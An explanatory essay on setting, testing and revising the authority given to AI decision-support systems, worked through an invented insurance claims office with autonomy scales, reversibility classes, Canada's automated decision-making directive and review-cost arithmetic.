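# How much authority to give AI decision-support systems: setting, testing and revising the limits

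## What it means to give an AI system authority over a decision

Companies and public bodies use software to help them decide which loan application looks risky, which job applicant to interview or which invoice to query. An AI decision-support system is software that ranks, recommends, drafts or carries out decisions that people or organisations are accountable for. If an insurer's software wrongly refuses a claim, the insurer is accountable for the refusal, and the customer will complain to the insurer.

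Delegated authority is what an organisation permits a system to decide or do without fresh human approval. Anyone who installs an AI decision-support system has to settle how far that authority extends, how fast the system may act, and how many cases it may handle.

Suppose an insurance office receives 2,000 claims every working day, or 250 an hour over eight hours. Its AI system reads each claim and recommends paying it, refusing it or referring it for fraud investigation. Claims handlers see the recommendation next to the claim. The office must still decide whether the AI may do more than recommend.

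### What a system can do and what it may do

Suppose the claims system is connected to the office's bank and can pay customers. That connection doesn't give it the right to pay them. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu from a group that develops specifications for digital identity, separates functionality, what a system is able to do, from authority, the legitimate right to act. Each can exist without the other. The software might pay the right sum on a claim that nobody had authorised it to handle. It might also stay within its permissions and still do damage because somebody set them badly.

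Rules and professional habit keep human staff from treating ability as permission. A new clerk who finds that her password opens the payments screen will usually understand that she isn't allowed to pay people. Software lacks this understanding, so Bucci and Lu want the limit built into access controls and into a check at the moment of action, which refuses by default whenever it can't confirm the permission. They also point to a less obvious gap between the permission a manager intends and its technical form. If the manager means "pay small storm claims until the backlog clears", the access rule may record only that the system can pay claims.

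Delegated authority is usually narrower than that of the person granting it, and it expires after a set time or when a task is done. The office can also raise it or take it back. A promotion gate is a condition the system must meet before its authority rises, and a demotion trigger is an event or measurement that lowers its authority. Both are fixed in advance.

### Advice that settles the outcome

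Bucci and Lu hold that systems which only advise influence decisions but exercise no authority. On their account, an operation involves authority when it commits resources or changes the state of something, such as by moving money out of an account. This is a sensible rule for setting permissions because it identifies which operations to restrict, but it is a poor guide to who or what is shaping the results.

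Tony Bader, chief operating officer of Innovative Solutions, takes up that second matter in *The autonomy paradox*, a 2026 opinion piece for the World Economic Forum. He describes a recruiter working from an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each signs the final decision, but by then the software has already determined what they see first and what they never see. Bader does not measure how often this happens, but the mechanism is easy enough to follow in the claims office.

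An insurance claims handler opens her queue. The AI has put the claims it scores as suspicious at the top, so they get her best attention, and the ones at the bottom get a glance before she goes home. She reads a summary of the first claim, which mentions that the customer claimed twice last year but omits that both claims concerned the same burst pipe. "Refer for fraud investigation" is preselected. She can accept it with one click, but she has to write a reason to change it. Although she has full authority over this claim, the customer will very probably face an investigation.

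This could happen even if she were careful, because the contrary evidence never reached her. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong, is a separate hazard, and approval can also become routine. The agreement rate (the share of cases in which human reviewers reach the same decision as the system) would look excellent in an office run like this. Bader advises recording what the system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default, as well as who approved the result. That seems right, and it implies that restricting a system to advice limits its permissions but not necessarily its effect.

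### From ten levels to four

Engineers studied how to divide work between people and machines long before anyone applied the question to insurance. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, where a computer could take over part of the work from an operator at the surface. Later writers credit Sheridan and Verplank with a ten-step scale of automation that became the standard reference.

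*Automation* (2003), a chapter of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, includes a version of the scale. At the first level, the system offers no help. At the next three, it offers a complete set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At the fifth, it carries out an action if the user approves, and at the sixth, it gives the user a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. At the seventh, it acts and then informs the user. At the eighth, it informs the user only on request, and at the ninth, only if it determines that doing so is necessary. At the tenth, it acts with no human intervention.

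The FAA chapter also uses the scale to recommend that automation do no more than suggest a preferred option when a task carries greater uncertainty and risk. This advice treats suggestions as fairly safe, but Bader's examples give reason to check how a suggestion reaches the person before relying on that limit.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed a weakness in the single scale by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They observed that a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the handler's case, the software gathered and summarised the evidence with nobody involved, and was low on the scale only for choosing an action.

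For an office deciding what to permit, ten steps are more than it can use. Four authority levels cover the practical choices.

| Authority level | What happens to a claim | Nearest steps on the ten-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| Advises only | The AI recommends; a handler makes the decision and carries it out | Offers options, narrows them, or suggests one |
| Acts after approval | The AI prepares the payment or letter and sends it once a handler approves that claim | Executes on approval |
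| Acts and is reviewed afterwards | The AI sends the payment or letter; a handler looks at every case later | Executes, then informs the user |
| Acts and is checked by sample | The AI sends the payment or letter; a handler looks at some cases | Executes, and informs on request |

The veto step fits best with the levels at which the system acts, even though a person has a chance to look first. If a payment goes out at noon unless somebody objects, nobody has approved it, since silence may only mean that the handler was away. The top two steps of the old scale go beyond all four levels, because even when people check only a sample, they still choose what to inspect.

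Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rebuilt the scale around the person. An agent, in their usage, is software containing one or more AI models that takes actions in some environment, and they define its autonomy as how far its designers mean it to operate without its user. They then name five roles for that user:

- An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
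- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with it, and can take over at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The approver that Feng and colleagues describe reviews fewer claims than a handler at the "acts after approval" level, who sees every one. An agent with an approver might pay hundreds of routine claims without review and ask for approval only on the large ones, so it would hold two authority levels at once. The agent must also recognise which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

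The paper's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. It describes how one agent, given the same tools and the same request for a research report, would behave with the user in each of the five roles. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a less capable one may run unattended on a simple, well-defined job.

Their proposal for measuring autonomy fits a little awkwardly with the idea that autonomy is a design decision, because it seems to measure mainly capability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks and assigns it the highest autonomy level if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, the evaluator adds human help a step at a time until the agent succeeds. The result is the least help the agent needs. This is still useful to know, because an office would be unwise to permit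 more autonomy than the test supports, though it may permit much less.

### Autonomy and agency

A system's autonomy, or how much it does without asking, is separate from what it has the means to do. Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends heavily on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator, and which works through large volumes of sums all day without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has low autonomy and high agency.

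Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turn the distinction between autonomy and agency into two axes. For autonomy, they adapt the five user roles to show who has to approve what. For agency, they add five levels of their own. At the first level, the system only reasons over text that someone gives it. At the second, it has safe local tools, such as a checker that flags missing fields in a form. At the third, it can read outside sources but change nothing. At the fourth, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records. At the fifth, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as final submissions, updates to authoritative records, and payments.

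In this scheme, reversibility belongs on the agency axis. It means how far, how fast and at what cost an organisation can undo the effects of a decision. Safin and Balta insist that it is a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. A handler's approval may make a wrong payment less likely, but it does not help recover the money once it has gone. If the claims office holds payments until five o'clock, it has an undo window, a period in which it can still correct a wrong decision at acceptable cost. The window is the same length whether a person or the software released the payment.

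The two axes show combinations that a single scale would hide. In one of the paper's examples, a system continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard without anyone approving each step, but it cannot alter any official record. In another, a system updates database records and sends formal notices, but only when a human operator explicitly commands each action.

Feng and colleagues stress that a system's autonomy and its reach can vary independently, but Safin and Balta argue that in regulated work the two constrain each other. More autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct errors, so the system's reach has to shrink to what it can handle reliably alone. This reasoning is plausible, but Safin and Balta describe their curves of equally workable designs as qualitative, and nobody has yet fitted them to data from real deployments.

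### Scope, speed and scale

An authority level does not determine a system's scope, speed or scale. Scope is which cases the system may handle, speed is how quickly it may act, and scale is how many cases it may handle before someone checks.

An AI system can have authority over only some of the items in a single stream of work. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector organisation whose agent sorts incoming documents and forwards each one by email to the responsible unit. The agent sends a document on its own when the classifier's confidence is high, but a human expert reviews it first if confidence falls below a threshold.

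Speed matters even when the number of cases stays the same. Suppose the claims system starts at eight in the morning and could finish the day's 2,000 claims in ten minutes. By the time staff arrive at nine and spot a fault, it has already processed every claim. If the office limits the system to 250 claims an hour, 1,750 are still untouched at nine. The office might also limit scale separately, letting the system pay instantly but making it stop after 100 claims until a handler has looked at them. Even a slow system can operate at enormous scale. If it makes one payment every two minutes, day and night, for thirty days with nobody checking, it makes 21,600 payments. The office wants to limit its exposure, which is the number of wrong decisions the system makes before somebody notices a fault and stops it.

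Because the settings are separate, a system that acts alone may do less harm than one that only advises. Suppose an AI is wrong on one claim in twenty, a rate invented for illustration. If it pays only 40 simple claims a day by itself, it makes two wrong decisions. If it instead advises on all 2,000 claims, it makes 100 wrong recommendations a day, and handlers would have to catch 98 of them to match the first system. If they catch 80, then 20 wrong decisions reach customers, ten times as many as from the system with the higher authority level. This comparison ignores that some errors do far more harm than others. Still, judging the risk of an advisory system requires knowing how many cases it advises on and how many bad recommendations people catch.

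### Blanket trust and blanket restriction

An organisation can also give the system blanket trust, letting it act in every case without limits set by type of decision. The claims AI would then pay, refuse and refer all 2,000 claims itself. Supporters of blanket trust may accept that the software makes mistakes but think that it makes fewer than handlers do, and that people who step in will on balance make things worse. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of full autonomy outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they accept that human intervention can make things worse when the information is too complex for the user to follow. Customers with good claims would also get their money sooner under blanket trust.

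Blanket restriction means forbidding the system, or requiring prior human approval in every case, whatever the stakes. The office would switch the AI off, or have a handler approve each of the 2,000 claims before anything happened. A named person would then be responsible for every decision, and the office would not have to trust a rule for telling safe cases from dangerous ones. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), whose argument Safin and Balta draw on, hold that risks to people rise steadily with autonomy. They favour partly autonomous systems under meaningful human oversight, which is milder than a ban. But a manager who agrees that risk rises with autonomy, and doubts that anyone can predict which claims will go wrong, has a reason to require approval for all of them.

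## Sorting decisions by the cost of an error and the chance of undoing it

The office can work out what would happen if a given kind of claim went wrong, even if nobody can predict which claims will. A customer wrongly sent to the fraud investigators suffers the same harm whether the software makes that mistake once a year or every day. Because the consequences of an error don't depend on how good the AI is, the office can sort its decisions before testing the software.

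An organisation should sort decisions by the cost of an error and the chance of undoing it before anyone discusses the system's quality, because a single accuracy figure combines very different errors. In an invented example, an AI handles 2,000 claims in a day. It recommends paying 1,700, refusing 240 and referring 60 for fraud investigation, and one recommendation in twenty is wrong in each group. The system is 95 per cent accurate, and its 100 errors consist of 85 wrong payments, 12 wrong refusals and 3 wrong referrals. A manager who starts from the accuracy figure may never ask about the wrong fraud referrals.

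Canadian federal departments have to work in roughly this order. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board of Canada, the cabinet committee that oversees how departments operate, requires an impact assessment before an automated decision system goes into production. Departments use a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. They first complete it at the start of the design phase, when there is no system to test, and again before launch to check that the answers still describe what they built.

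### Listing the decisions

The AI used for claims recommends paying, refusing or referring each one, so those three go on the list. It also orders the queue, writes the summaries and preselects an option, any of which can determine the outcome of a claim before a handler has thought about it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is similarly broad. It covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, and defines an administrative decision as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

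Under that definition, opening a fraud investigation into a customer would probably count, since it could affect whether she receives money she is owed. A private insurer doesn't have to follow Canadian government rules, but the definition is worth using. Without it, staff could easily treat a fraud referral as internal routing, since it involves no payment or letter, and leave it off the list.

Some entries will be too broad. "Refuse", for example, covers both a £60 claim for a cracked phone and a claim from a family whose roof has blown off. The office should split an entry until a mistake would have roughly the same consequences for every claim in it. It shouldn't go much further, because staff are unlikely to maintain a list of two hundred categories.

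### What it takes to undo a decision

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on a discussion forum, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. It distinguishes effects that fade by themselves once people stop sustaining them from effects that somebody has to work to reverse. The effect of a short delay to a small payment mostly fades, while a wrong refusal stands until someone overturns it.

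The easiest question to settle is whether anyone can technically restore the earlier state, but even here specialists classify emails differently. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, lists sending an external email among irreversible tasks. Safin and Balta class the emails in their document-sorting example as reversible, because the people who receive them can correct a mistake. The two positions are compatible because Safin and Balta's emails go to a unit inside the organisation, where a colleague who gets the wrong document can pass it on. Once a customer has read a letter refusing her claim, the office can't take it back. An office therefore has to know who will receive a message, as well as the type of operation, to judge whether an error can be undone.

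It also matters who bears the cost of correcting an error. When the office overpays a customer, it bears the cost of getting the money back and loses whatever it can't recover. When it wrongly refuses a claim, the customer has to borrow money for the plumber and spend her evenings writing letters before anyone admits a mistake. The office's accounts will show the first kind of cost but probably not the second, so the office will be tempted to underestimate the cost of fixing an error when other people bear it.

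A refused payment may stay correctable for longer than the harm to the person who needed it. A refused customer might have six months to appeal, but if she needs a hotel room tonight, winning the appeal months later won't give her one. The four impact levels in the Canadian directive partly account for this by pairing reversibility with duration. Effects at Level I are typically "reversible and brief", those at Level III are hard to reverse and ongoing, and those at Level IV are "irreversible and perpetual". A refusal that the office overturns after five months may belong higher on that scale than we would expect of a decision that can be appealed.

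Being able to reverse a decision is of little use if nobody discovers the mistake in time. Customers quickly notice errors against them but have much less reason to report errors in their favour, so an overpayment can go undetected until somebody audits the file. Even customers who notice an error against them may not complain. If a third of the 12 people the AI wrongly refuses each day appeal and win, the office corrects four decisions and leaves eight standing, although it could reverse all 12.

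This suggests measuring how often the office reverses its mistakes, as well as whether it could. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system. An office with such records could stop guessing about the eight. The paper also proposes that ways of challenging a decision should be "timely, effective, and easy to access".

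Finally, the errors that look most harmless one at a time can add up to a loss that the office can't recover. Suppose each of the 85 wrong payments a day is £30 too high. Over 250 working days, that comes to 21,250 payments and £637,500. If the letter, phone call and bookkeeping needed to recover each overpayment cost £35, the office would lose money on every recovery and will write off the whole sum. The overpayments may also enter the claims history that the office uses to set next year's premiums, so customers who were never overpaid would help pay for them.

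### Why it can pay to keep a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave a reason for caution about irreversible decisions that doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. They considered whether to develop a natural area when development is permanent and the future benefits of preservation are uncertain. If better information about those benefits is coming, a planner may do better to wait, even when developing now has a positive expected value, because undeveloped land can still be built on later. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value, or loosely option value.

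The claims office faces a small version of this problem whenever a claim looks suspicious. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a claim is fraudulent. Compared with paying the claim, referring it saves £2,000 if it is fraudulent, but does £3,000 of harm if the customer is honest, and withdrawing the referral won't repair that harm. The £3,000 is a stand-in, since nobody can price a false accusation precisely. A repairer's report due next week will show whether the claim is fraudulent, but waiting for it costs £200 in extra handling, whatever it shows.

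The office can act in one of two periods, today or next week, and its choices have these expected values:

- Refer today: 0.7 × £2,000 − 0.3 × £3,000 = £500.
- Wait a week, but refer without reading the report: £500 − £200 = £300.
- Wait a week, read the report, and refer only if it shows fraud: 0.7 × £2,000 − £200 = £1,200.

A manager who forgets about the report compares £500 for referring the claim today with £300 for waiting, and refers it. One who remembers the report compares £500 with £1,200 and waits. The option value is the £900 difference between waiting with the report and waiting without it. This equals the expected harm to honest customers that the report prevents, which is 30 per cent of £3,000. Waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than £900.

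Waiting is the better choice here only because a referral can do lasting harm and the report may change the decision. If the office could withdraw a referral and leave no trace of harm, it should refer today and withdraw next week if the report clears the customer. That would be worth £1,400, more than waiting. If the report were never going to arrive, waiting would be worth only £300, and the office should act now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the general point that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance, and that the size of any gain is an empirical question. An office that holds suspicious claims for a fortnight "to be careful", without looking for new evidence, bears the losses from delay without learning anything that could improve its decision.

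The choice is also usually less stark than in the example. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that some results about option value need changing when a decision maker can choose how much to develop, rather than all or nothing. The office can likewise take a middle course, such as asking the customer for photographs, or paying the undisputed part of the claim while it waits for the report. Waiting also sometimes does permanent damage, as when rain keeps coming through the roof, and then neither choice can be fully undone.

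The same reasoning applies to permissions. An AI system's first months of use provide information about its mistakes that nobody had at launch. The office can withhold authority over hard-to-reverse decisions during those months and grant it later, but it can't undo the harm from granting it too soon. This is a reason to wait only if somebody collects and studies the mistakes.

### Which features of a task should limit authority

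Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it to AI systems or people. Four bear directly on how much a system may decide alone: criticality, uncertainty, verifiability and reversibility. Some of the others, such as computing cost, have little to do with that question.

Criticality is how much the task matters and how severe the consequences of failure are. Uncertainty covers ambiguous inputs and surroundings, as well as doubt about whether the task will succeed. A £90,000 claim after a house fire is critical even if the paperwork is perfect, while a £40 claim with two contradictory receipts is uncertain even though a mistake would do little harm. An office that sorts claims only by the amount of money will miss the uncertainty in the smaller claim.

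Verifiability is how easy and cheap it is to check a result. The office can compare a payment with a repair invoice in a minute. Checking a refusal may take somebody who knows the policy wording half an hour. A fraud referral may take months to prove right or wrong, and some are never settled. When a task's outcome is too expensive or subjective to verify, Tomašev and colleagues want the person or system delegating it to break it into smaller parts until somebody can check each one. Deciding whether a claim is honest is a poor task by this standard. The office could instead have the AI check whether the policy was in force on the day of the storm and whether the invoice matches the quote, and leave the remaining judgement to an investigator.

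They connect reversibility most closely with permissions. They would give a system standing permission for routine tasks that are low in criticality and easy to reverse. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, they would grant access only when a task requires it and only until the task ends, with human approval where appropriate. They apply a similar rule when a task fails partway through. The delegator can automatically hand a reversible task to another system, but if the task is irreversible and critical, the work should stop or a person should step in.

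Verifiability and reversibility also affect each other, because a check helps only if it finishes while the office can still act on the result. If a payment leaves the bank at five o'clock, the office can easily finish a one-minute check in time, but a three-day check would reveal an error only after the money was practically unrecoverable. A decision that is easy to verify but impossible to undo needs to be checked before it takes effect.

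The framework is conceptual. Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments, so they can't show that organisations that sort tasks this way make fewer harmful mistakes. They also don't provide a scale for criticality or reversibility that two managers could apply separately and expect to agree on. The four characteristics are useful as prompts for debate among people who know the work, but not as measurements.

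### The three decisions, sorted

For the claims office, the answers might look like this. They are judgements about an invented business, and a real insurer would base its answers on its own records of recoveries, appeals and withdrawn referrals.

| | Overpayment | Wrong refusal | Wrong fraud referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the office undo it? | Mostly: it can stop the payment before five o'clock or ask for the money back | It can pay after an appeal, but can't give back the time without money | It can withdraw the referral, but perhaps not the suspicion |
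| Who pays for the error? | The office | The customer, until she wins | The customer, possibly for good |
| How long is the undo window? | Hours at little cost, then months at rising cost | Until the appeal deadline, or until her savings run out | Until someone outside the fraud team acts on it |
| Who is likely to notice? | Staff who audit payments | The customer, who may not appeal | Possibly nobody, if the customer never learns why her claim stalled |
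| Can small errors build up? | Yes, into sums too scattered to recover | Yes, if most customers don't appeal | Yes, if old referrals make new claims look suspicious |
| Resulting class | Low cost, mostly reversible | Higher cost, partly reversible | High cost, treat as irreversible |

The more serious errors are less common. In the invented figures, the office makes 85 wrong payments and 3 wrong referrals a day, so a team trying to reduce the total will naturally work on payments. Eliminating a third of the payment errors would raise the system's accuracy from 95 to about 96.4 per cent, but three people a day would still wrongly come under suspicion.

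The classes also depend on conditions that the table leaves out. A payment is "mostly recoverable" only if the customer is honest and has a known address and money in the bank. If the AI pays £20,000 to a fraudster who closes the account that evening, the payment is irreversible and belongs with the referrals. This is a good reason to give large payments to newly changed bank details their own entry in the table.

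### How sorting goes wrong

Tomašev and colleagues include flagging a database entry among their examples of reversible tasks. In the claims office, a fraud referral might consist of exactly that, with the AI changing one field from "normal" to "refer". A handler can change the field back with a click, but this doesn't undo what people have already done because of the flag. An investigator may have phoned the customer's employer to ask where she was on the night of the fire. If the office shares its fraud markers with other insurers, one of them may have copied the flag and raised her premium.

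It is easy to mistake an action that the software can reverse for one that leaves the customer no worse off, because the people who sort the decisions are often the ones who know the software best. When asked whether they can reverse an action, they will answer accurately about their own system. The office will get a different answer if it asks someone who handles complaints what a customer would still have lost a month after the correction.

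A scoring system can also hide irreversibility by adding it to other factors. The Canadian questionnaire gives up to 169 points for risk. At most 52 come from the section on impact, which covers reversibility and duration alongside effects on rights, health and income, and at most 8 come from the section on the type of decision. A project with the maximum in both sections and no points elsewhere would score 60, or 36 per cent, which puts it at Level II, "moderate impact". This is an extreme case, since no real project would score zero in every other section, but it shows how much the result can depend on factors other than impact and the type of decision.

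Under the 2023 text of the directive, a system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, and the 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire still uses the four levels. It also takes 15 per cent off the risk score of a project that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for consultation and safeguards. A project with 96 risk points would drop from 57 per cent to 48, and so from Level III to Level II. Some of those safeguards, such as better data, may well prevent errors, but they don't make an error easier to undo.

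A more troubling problem is that the Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is prudent for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for protection it can't confirm. For questions about risk, it can understate the danger, because a department that doesn't know whether people recover from its mistakes will get a lower score than one that knows they don't.

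A claims office can avoid these problems by classing each decision by its worst answer instead of its average, and by treating "we don't know" as a bad answer until somebody finds out. Applied strictly, though, this rule will class every decision as irreversible. A customer who spends an evening worrying about a late £40 payment never gets the evening back. If that is enough to require a handler's approval, the office will end up restricting every decision, and all customers will wait longer. The office therefore needs to sort decisions by the cost of an error as well as the chance of undoing it. The lost evening is permanent but minor, so the office can reasonably accept it.

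A sound classification can also go out of date while the software stays the same. The Secretariat advises departments to review their assessments more often when a system's surroundings change rapidly. Suppose the claims office's bank replaces its five o'clock payment run with instant transfers. The AI is no more likely to overpay than before, and its test results still hold. But the office no longer has hours in which to stop a wrong payment at almost no cost, so the overpayment column in its table is out of date.

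## Choosing how much authority to start with

Once the office knows roughly how much harm an error does in each kind of claim, it can work out whether a handler should check the AI's decision before it takes effect. A check prevents some errors, but it uses a handler's time and keeps the customer waiting. The check is worthwhile if the errors it prevents would have done more harm than the lost time and the wait.

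### The review-cost rule

The calculation needs four numbers:

- e is the share of cases the AI gets wrong.
- m is the share of those errors that reviewers miss.
- K is the average cost of an error, after the office has recovered what it can.
- r is the cost of reviewing one case, including the delay.

If the AI acts alone, its errors cost an average of eK per case. If a handler reviews every case first, only the missed errors get through, and the average cost is emK + r. Prior review is therefore cheaper when

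e(1 − m)K > r.

The left side is the loss that review prevents on an average case.

Suppose the office has a set of claims that are simpler than the mixed workload in the earlier examples. The AI wrongly pays out £500 on 2 per cent of these claims, reviewers miss half of its errors, and each review costs £3. The office recovers 90 per cent of the wrong payments, at a cost of £20 each, and loses the full £500 on the rest. K is then 0.9 × £20 + 0.1 × £500 = £68. Review saves 0.02 × 0.5 × £68 = £0.68 a case, which is less than the £3 it costs. With 2,000 such claims a day, the office would spend £6,000 on review to prevent £1,360 of losses.

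If the office recovers nothing, K is £500 and review now saves £5 a case, although the software and the reviewers are no better or worse than before. With these figures, review saves money whenever K is above £300, which happens when the office recovers less than about 42 per cent of its wrong payments. A manager deciding whether to keep review may learn more from the recovery records than from another accuracy report.

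K is easy to get wrong. It has to include customers' losses, or the office would never check a refusal. A recovery rate of 90 per cent also assumes that someone finds the incorrect payments.

Average costs can mislead too. Suppose the AI makes 40 errors in a day, of which 36 cost £50 each and 4 cost £4,550 each, an average of £500. If reviewers catch 20 of the small errors and none of the large ones, they catch half of the errors but save £1,000, rather than the £10,000 calculated by multiplying 20 errors by the average cost. The office should weight m by the cost of the missed errors.

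### Checking before or afterwards

The same arithmetic helps the office choose between reviewing each payment before it is made and checking it later that day. Suppose a handler can recover a wrong payment for £20 if it is found the same day, but can't recover it after that. Prior review costs £3 a case, while a later check costs £2 because no customer is waiting. Both find half of the errors. The expected total is £3 + 0.02 × 0.5 × £500 = £8 a case with prior review, and £2 + 0.02 × (0.5 × £20 + 0.5 × £500) = £7.20 with a later check. The office therefore saves 80p a case on average by letting the system pay and checking the payments afterwards.

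If finding a mistake later can't undo any of the harm, as is true of most of the harm from a false fraud referral, the later check costs £2 and does not reduce the £10 loss.

### When reviewers overturn correct decisions

Reviewers also turn right answers into wrong ones. Let f be the share of correct outputs that they change, and L the average cost of such a change. Prior review then pays only when

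e(1 − m)K > r + (1 − e)fL.

Even a small f matters, because most of the decisions reviewers see are correct. On a day with 2,000 claims and 40 errors, a team that misses half of the errors corrects 20. If it also refuses 1 per cent of the 1,960 claims that the AI was right to pay, it creates about 20 new errors. At £200 each, these add £1.96 a case to the £3 cost of review. If the office can't recover wrong payments, review saves £5 a case before these costs and 4p after them.

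People overturn correct answers often enough to matter. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid online participants to judge whether statements were true or false, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the AI was confident, participants were less accurate than if they had simply followed it, which means they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. The economists attribute nearly all of this to overconfidence, because participants gave too much weight to their own impressions. The participants were members of the public without training in fact-checking, so a claims office should measure f among its own handlers rather than use the study's error rate.

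### Why poor review doesn't justify autonomy

Suppose the office recovers nothing and reviewers miss 80 per cent of the errors. Review then saves £2 a case (0.02 × 0.2 × £500) but costs £3, so a manager might conclude that the AI should pay claims by itself.

The calculation supports the narrower conclusion that this review isn't worth its cost. Unreviewed errors still cost £10 a case, against £11 with the poor review, and having a handler decide without the AI may cost less than either. If a handler's decision takes £6 of time and handlers get 0.5 per cent of these claims wrong, the human-only cost is £6 + 0.005 × £500 = £8.50, the lowest of the three. If handlers are wrong as often as the AI, at 2 per cent, their decisions cost £16, and the AI alone is cheapest.

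The office could also improve the review, or hold payments long enough to recover 90 per cent of the wrong ones. With that hold, the AI alone would cost £1.36 a case, plus the cost of the delay, compared with £3 for even a perfect reviewer.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, set up the same three-way choice for chest X-rays: the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI's prediction. For each level of AI prediction, they choose the option with the lowest total of the expected cost of diagnostic errors and the cost of the radiologist's time. They found that radiologists took about as long with the AI as without it. If that is true of claims handlers, a proper review costs about as much as a fresh decision, and an estimate of £3 for r is too low.

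### Whether people with AI beat the better of the two alone

Offices often put a handler and an AI on the same case, hoping each will catch the other's mistakes. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments containing 370 measured effects. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to beat that standard when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are weak evidence of how good current systems are, but people's habits in using advice may have changed less.

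The radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues shows in more detail what goes wrong. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients, and varied whether the radiologist also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, both or neither. Accuracy here means agreement with a standard set by five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was highly confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their average accuracy.

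Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes behind this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, though it was based on the same X-ray they had read. A claims handler would make the second mistake if she distrusted a claim because the invoice had no date, then took a high fraud score as confirmation when the missing date had produced that score.

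According to calculations from the radiology experiment, most patients should go either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more patients would do best with a radiologist who sees the prediction, so training might change this result. The AI was also an academic model from 2019 that used only images. A newer system that could read the clinical history might leave the radiologist with less to add.

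The fact-checking experiment tested the alternative of giving each case to either a person or the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky first measured how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence, then used the results to design five policies and tested them on participants. Each policy's predicted accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of its measured accuracy. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and sent the remaining statements to people, and it was significantly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements added almost nothing, so the improvement over the AI alone came mostly from dividing the cases between people and the AI.

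That result used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the economists estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would send a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. This is a forecast, because they combined the new model's assessments with the earlier measurements of people and ran no new human experiment. The same method had predicted well once before.

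### Dividing cases by confidence

The claims office could divide its work in the same way. Suppose the AI is confident about 1,600 of the day's 2,000 claims and wrong on 0.5 per cent of them, which is 8 errors. It is unsure about the other 400 and wrong on 8 per cent, which is 32 errors, so the overall error rate is still 2 per cent. If each error loses £500 that can't be recovered, and reviewers miss half the errors, review would save an average of £1.25 on each confident claim and £20 on each unsure one. Each review costs £3, so only the unsure claims are worth checking.

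| Policy | Cost of review | Cost of remaining errors | Total for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | £0 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Review all 2,000 claims | £6,000 | £10,000 | £16,000 |
| Review the 400 unsure claims | £1,200 | £12,000 | £13,200 |

The gain depends on the AI's confidence being calibrated, meaning that the AI is right about as often as its confidence implies. Suppose its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, with 2 per cent of the claims in each group wrong. Reviewing 400 claims would then leave 36 errors and cost £19,200 in total, more than reviewing everything. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* also assumes calibrated estimates for its policies.

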